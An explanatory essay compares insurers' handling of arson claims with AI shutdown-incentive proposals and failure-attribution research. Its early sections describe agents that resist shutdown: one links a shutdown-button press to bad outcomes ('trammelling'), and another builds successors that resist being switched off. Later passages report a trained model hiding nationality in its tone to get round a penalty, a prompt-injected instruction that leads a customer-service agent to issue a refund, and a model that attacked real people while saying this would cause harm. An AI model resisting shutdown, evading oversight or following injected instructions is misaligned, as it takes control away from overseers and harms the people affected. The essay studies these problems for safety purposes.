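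Thorstad's main objection is to how much reward the agent gives up. If a short run offers 1 coin and a long run offers 100, an agent that picks each half the time averages 50.5 coins, yet it counts as perfectly useful by Cullen and colleagues' measure. The loss has no upper limit, because the designer of the grid can always put more coins at the end of the long run. Part of this loss is intended, since an agent that would do anything to keep running for more coins would also block its shutdown button. But a delivery robot should recharge its battery rather than choose at random whether to, and the designer would have to find a way to allow that.

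A POST agent might also influence the button without changing the overall chance of a press. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* discusses this worry under the name "trammelling". Suppose the chance of a press is one half, and a separate coin toss makes a long run worth 10 on heads and 0 on tails. If the agent arranges for the press to happen only on tails, and always then, the chance of a long run is still one half, but every long run is now worth 10. The agent has again linked the press to bad news, this time without preferring long runs to short ones.

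The agents that a POST agent builds are also a problem, as they were for the compensated robot. If a successor that resists shutdown would do the job slightly better, the original agent may have no reason to avoid building it. Supporters of the proposal reply that the agent wouldn't give up anything to hide what it was doing, so people would have a good chance of noticing.

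## Judging causes afterwards compared with removing the motive beforehand

Supporters of Thornley's proposal expect people to notice if an agent builds a machine that resists shutdown. An insurer that refuses arsonists' claims also depends on detecting arson, and the payoffs determine how often it has to detect it.

### How often a payer has to catch the culprit

Suppose a payer promises B if an event occurs. The event occurs by itself with probability r, and causing it costs the agent c. If the agent causes it, the payer proves this with probability q, and the agent then gets no payment and pays a penalty F. An agent that causes the event expects (1 − q)B − qF − c, while an agent that waits expects rB. Causing the event brings no gain once

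q ≥ (B(1 − r) − c)/(B + F).

In the barn example, B is 10, r is 0.1 and c is 1, so the top of the fraction is 8. If the arsonist loses only the claim, the threshold is 80%, as before. Adding a penalty of 90 lowers it to 8%.

Heavy penalties therefore look like an easy substitute for investigation, but they hurt honest claimants. Suppose the payer wrongly blames a share w of them and imposes the same penalty. The detection rate it needs rises by only r × w, so with a penalty of 90 and w at 5%, it goes from 8% to 8.5%. But an honest claim is now worth 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 5, half of what the payer promised. If w reaches 10%, an honest claim is worth nothing, so an owner whose barn has burned down has no reason to make one. Without the penalty, that claim would be worth 9.

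Penalties also leave the agent a reason to hide what it did. When detection is exactly at the threshold, an arsonist expects to lose 8 by getting caught, whatever the size of the penalty. Halving the chance of detection is therefore worth 4, whether it falls from 80% to 40% or from 8% to 4%. If the agent can do that for less than 4, perhaps with a timer and an alibi, arson becomes profitable again. Pay on the baseline gives it no such reason, because the payment doesn't depend on whether it set the fire.

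Penalties in training can have the same effect, as when the model in the loan experiment learned to convey nationality through its tone.

### What data can show about one fire

Whoever gives the reward may know exactly what the agent did and still not know whether it caused the outcome. In 2000, Jin Tian and Judea Pearl derived the tightest bounds that data can place on the probability of necessity, the chance that the outcome would not have happened without the action.

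Suppose researchers choose at random which runs of some process include an action. The event occurs in 50% of the runs with the action and 10% of the runs without it. Of 100 runs with the action, 50 have the event. Because the choice was random, about 10 of those 100 would have had the event without the action. Even if all 10 are among the 50, the other 40 had the event only because of the action. The probability of necessity is therefore at least 40/50, or 0.8.

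It could also be as high as 1. Perhaps the 10 runs that would have had the event anyway are all among the 50 that didn't have it, because there the action prevented it. If p₁ is the event's probability with the action and p₀ its probability without, Tian and Pearl's limits for a randomised experiment are

max(0, (p₁ − p₀)/p₁) ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(1, (1 − p₀)/p₁).

Repeating the experiment wouldn't narrow this range, because no run happens both with the action and without it. If the payer knows that the action never prevents the event, the answer is exactly 0.8.

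Insurers can't assign behaviour at random, and their records can be misleading. Suppose half of all owners store petrol in their barns, and 50% of those barns burn, compared with 2% of the others. Treating these figures as experimental results gives a lower limit of 0.96. Now suppose somebody removes the petrol from a random sample of all barns, and 10% of the sample burns. Half of the sample never had petrol, and 2% of those barns burn, so 18% of the barns that had their petrol removed must burn. Owners who store petrol evidently have barns that are riskier in other ways. The correct lower limit is therefore (50 − 18)/50 = 0.64.

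Both 0.64 and 0.8 are above one half, so a court that requires only that a cause be more likely than not could find that the petrol caused a particular fire. But at 0.8, a payer that refused every such claim could be wrong one time in five, and it would need evidence about each case, not just averages, to identify the wrong refusals.

### Replaying an AI agent's run

An AI agent's developers can log every instruction it received, every action it took and every result that came back. They can then restore the situation before a chosen step, change one fact or action, and let the agent continue, to see roughly what would have happened otherwise. An investigator can't rerun the evening of a barn fire to see what would have happened if the owner hadn't lit a match.

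Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, gives the example of a customer-service agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Blaming the step that issued the refund would be a mistake, because the agent had already decided to do so one step earlier.

Shah's program finds the decision that caused a bad outcome by having the same model choose again at one step, with everything before it unchanged, and then letting the run continue. It repeats this many times to see how often the bad outcome still occurs. Choosing again at an early, irrelevant step also gives the model a new chance at the later step that matters, so the early step looks responsible too. Shah therefore blames the last step at which a new choice still changes the odds. He has tested the method on artificial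 cases with known answers, and it doesn't yet cover tools with real side effects.

Repeated replays give a payer the two percentages it needs for the probability of necessity, for the agent's actual situation instead of for barns in general. They still don't reveal the exact counterfactual, in which every background factor keeps its actual value. Language models choose their words partly at random. Even with that randomness turned off, a model on a provider's servers can give different answers to the same input because of rounding and how the servers group requests. Shah observed exact replays from a model running locally, one request at a time, with a fixed random seed. But once a replay departs from the original run, the model is responding to different text, and it is hard to say what the "same" random choice would be.

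A reconstruction has to match the surroundings as well as the model. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) treats whether a reconstructed situation is good enough to analyse as a separate question, and does not infer from matching observations that a repair would work.

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) avoid much of this difficulty by using a simulated back office for an online shop, which they can restore exactly. They gave 13 models the records of 62 failed runs by smaller models. Each of the 13 chose one action to replace, and the original agent then continued five times from that point. As a control, the researchers also restarted the agent from the same point with its original action. This control is essential because agents restarted at random points with their original actions succeeded 27.7% of the time.

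The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the control, though none of the differences between the 13 models was statistically reliable. There were five failures that no model repaired.

A successful repair doesn't always identify the cause. If lightning burns down a barn, an earlier call to the fire brigade might have saved it, but the delay didn't start the fire. Canale and Soulis accept that their score rewards an effective intervention, which may not be at the step where the trouble began.

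### How well investigators trace failures

Most research on tracing AI failures concerns multi-agent systems, in which several language models with different roles work on one task. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, a set of 184 failures from 127 such systems. For each failure, experts identified the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success, which is a version of the but-for test. The three experts spent 84 hours on this and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers.

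The researchers then asked language models to find the same mistakes. The best method for naming the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time. A different method was best at naming the exact step, at only 14.2%. The methods did better when their answers were totaled across failures, and all three correctly identified the agent responsible for the most failures in the system examined. A developer can use those totals to decide what to fix first, but they don't help a payer settle a single claim.

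Newer models are much better at identifying what caused a failure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several on Who&When, including Anthropic's Opus 5. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) used an older model, GPT-4o, but had it trace how each error spread through the run before choosing a cause.

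Some of the early difficulty came from missing evidence, since the Who&When logs contain what each agent produced but not what it received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 failures with complete logs, then hid parts of the logs to measure the difference that made.

| Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When in 2025, best method for each column | 53.5% | 14.2% |
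| Who&When, shorter runs, Opus 5 (Zheng and colleagues) | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| Who&When, longer runs, Opus 5 (Zheng and colleagues) | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Who&When, shorter runs, error tracing (Liao and colleagues) | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Who&When, longer runs, error tracing (Liao and colleagues) | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| 220 failures, outputs only (Chen and colleagues) | 54% | 17% |
| 220 failures, complete logs (Chen and colleagues) | 66% | 30% |
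| 220 failures, complete logs and replays (Chen and colleagues) | 67% | 33% |

Complete logs helped far more than replays did. The replays only checked candidate causes that a model had picked from the logs, so they helped little when the real cause wasn't among them.

These figures partly reflect disagreement about the right answer. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts independently label 289 runs. The experts disagreed in up to about 60% of cases about which step was at fault. In one example, an analyst blames an agent for not searching the web first, while another thinks starting with code was reasonable.

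The benchmarks use different rules for assigning blame. Suppose one agent makes up a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, lets it through. Who&When blames the first agent, because it made the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because the run was recoverable until the checker failed. This is the night watchman's case again, and replays can't settle who is to blame, because correcting either agent would have prevented the failure.

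*ReCast* (2026) describes a larger successor to Who&When whose makers inserted errors into successful runs and kept the 12,326 that then failed. Because the errors were planted, the cause of each failure is certain, although inserted errors may be easier or harder to find than the ones agents make on their own.

A payer also needs to know how often a judge accuses the innocent, but most of these tests contain only failures, so they don't measure this. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, also gave AI judges some successful programming runs. The two newest judges reported mistakes in 8 out of 10 and 10 out of 10 of these runs. Some may have been real mistakes that the agent later corrected. But if judges find mistakes in nearly every run, finding one in a failed run is poor evidence that it caused the failure. With a penalty of 90, blaming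 even one honest claimant in ten is too often.

A model that explains failures well may not be good at preventing them. Canale and Soulis also had some models watch runs live, with one chance to replace an action. GPT-6.1 Sol improved the success rate on the failing runs by 45.2 points when it diagnosed them afterwards, but by only 30.6 points when it supervised them live. As a live supervisor, it tended to step in too early, which left the agent free to make the same mistake later.

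### Asking the agent

Whoever gives the reward could also ask the agent whether it caused the event, and whether the event would have happened anyway. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, examine whether training can make an AI system answer such questions honestly. In their example, the developers of an AI weather reporter measure rainfall but not sunshine, so they can check only its answers about rainfall.

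They prove that no training method based only on feedback about the agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. Suppose a payer trains an agent on fires whose causes the payer knows. The training could produce an agent that reports what it believes, or one that reports whatever the payer would conclude from the evidence. Both give the same answers in training, because the payer's conclusions there are right. They differ only when the payer would be wrong, for instance because the petrol left no trace, and those are the cases in which the payer most needs to ask.

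The question of what would have happened otherwise is especially exposed to this problem, because the payer can almost never check the answer.

The theorem shows that this kind of training can't rule out lying, not that trained agents will lie. It also doesn't exclude methods that examine a system's internal activity. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple detector to read a model's internal activity. On the shorter Who&When runs, the detector found the failing step 47.6% of the time, while the model itself, Qwen 7B, identified it only 12.7% of the time when asked step by step. But the detector learned from steps that human experts had labelled, so it too may have learned to predict what experts would conclude.

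*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the UK AI Security Institute's investigation of a model that had attacked real people outside its test. In simulated replays, the model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people. An agent's answers are therefore most useful as leads that an investigator can test against the logs and with replays.

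### Where the two approaches resemble each other

Insurers and researchers on agent incentives have developed some similar ideas. The parallels below are interpretations, not results from either field, and each is only partial.

An insurer that accuses an owner of arson tries to show opportunity and motive, which correspond to the two halves of the path that a control incentive requires. A designer can rule out the incentive if either half is missing, provided the diagram is accurate. A court can't rule out arson just because no motive has been shown. In the Brisbane factory case, the judge found that the director had lit the fires without finding that he had a motive. Having both opportunity and motive is also weak evidence of arson, since an over-insured owner always has both, whether or not he sets a fire.

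The two fields also define intention differently. Ward and colleagues note that their definition captures what lawyers call direct intent, which covers only outcomes the agent wanted. Indirect intent also covers side effects that were almost certain to follow. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, Bob doesn't intend to destroy Alice's car when he burns his garage for the insurance. A court that infers intention when a side effect was almost certain could decide that he did, and his liability insurer might then refuse to pay for the car.

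Indemnity resembles the compensation in indifference methods, since both aim to leave the agent equally well off whether or not the event happens.

Insurance and the robot's compensation differ in how much they cover. An insurer pays for the listed property up to a fixed sum. If the owner has also bet 1,000 that the barn won't burn, the insurer doesn't cover the lost bet when it does, so full cover on the barn doesn't make the bet attractive. The robot's compensation covers its whole expected loss, including losses from its own reckless choices, so it would take a similar bet that it won't be shut down. Insurers also commonly charge a deductible, which leaves owners slightly worse off after a loss, while exact compensation leaves the robot indifferent to shutdown. An insurer can also look up what similar barns sell for, whereas the robot's compensation depends on forecasts of its own future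 reward.

Third, the two approaches treat accidents alike. An insurer pays the owner who left a lamp burning, and the agent in the ice cream example may take the short path after accidentally knocking the man into the river. Neither rule punishes the accident, because neither the owner nor the agent had anything to gain by planning it.

Here the differences favour the insurer. Its customer gets back only what the fire destroyed, while the ice cream agent ends up with 10 instead of 1. The insurer can also raise a careless owner's premium, and it still refuses to pay if it can prove that the owner meant to start the fire. The path-specific objective, however, treats deliberate and accidental pushes alike. The injured person in the ice cream example is a bystander, who gets nothing from an arrangement between the agent and its designer.

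### What each approach has to know

| Approach | What the payer or designer has to know | When |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing claims | What the agent did and whether it mattered, in enough cases to reach the threshold | After the event |
| Indemnity | What the event cost the agent | After the event |
| Path-specific objective | What to protect, every route by which the agent could affect it, and how it would develop under the baseline | Before the agent acts |
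| Compensation | What reward the agent can expect with the event and without it | Before the agent's next action |

Mistakes in this knowledge affect the two methods differently. Suppose an insurer needs to prove arson in 80% of cases but proves it in only 70%. Arson then yields 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2, compared with 1 for waiting, so every agent that cares only about money burns its barn, and the insurer pays an average of 3 a season instead of 1. Now suppose a payer that pays on the baseline thinks the natural chance of a fire is 0.2 when it is really 0.1. It pays 2 a season instead of 1, but still gives nobody a reason to light a fire.

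That advantage disappears if the agent can influence the estimate, for instance by bringing petrol into the barn. Designers have to anticipate such routes, and Farquhar and colleagues assume a causal model that includes them. An investigator only has to explain one fire after it happens, and can follow the evidence to a method nobody foresaw. For example, a business owner bought 80 litres of flammable floor cleaner before his country house burned down, and the insurer didn't need a policy that mentioned floor cleaner.

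The approaches also suit different agents. Removing the motive works on an agent that responds to its reward, but not on one that burns barns out of spite or from a habit it learned in training. Refusing to pay at least keeps the money from such an agent, and a penalty may deter it if it cares about the penalty.

A payer can combine the two approaches, first by removing the investigators' motive to favour a particular finding. An insurer saves money whenever its investigator finds arson, and a model rewarded for naming culprits has a reason to name one in every run. Farquhar and colleagues mention judges, whom society may ask to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences. A payer can approach similar neutrality by paying investigators the same whatever they conclude, but flat pay gives them no reason to look carefully. If replays or planted errors provide cases with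 known answers, the payer can mix these in with the real ones and reward investigators for judging the known cases correctly.
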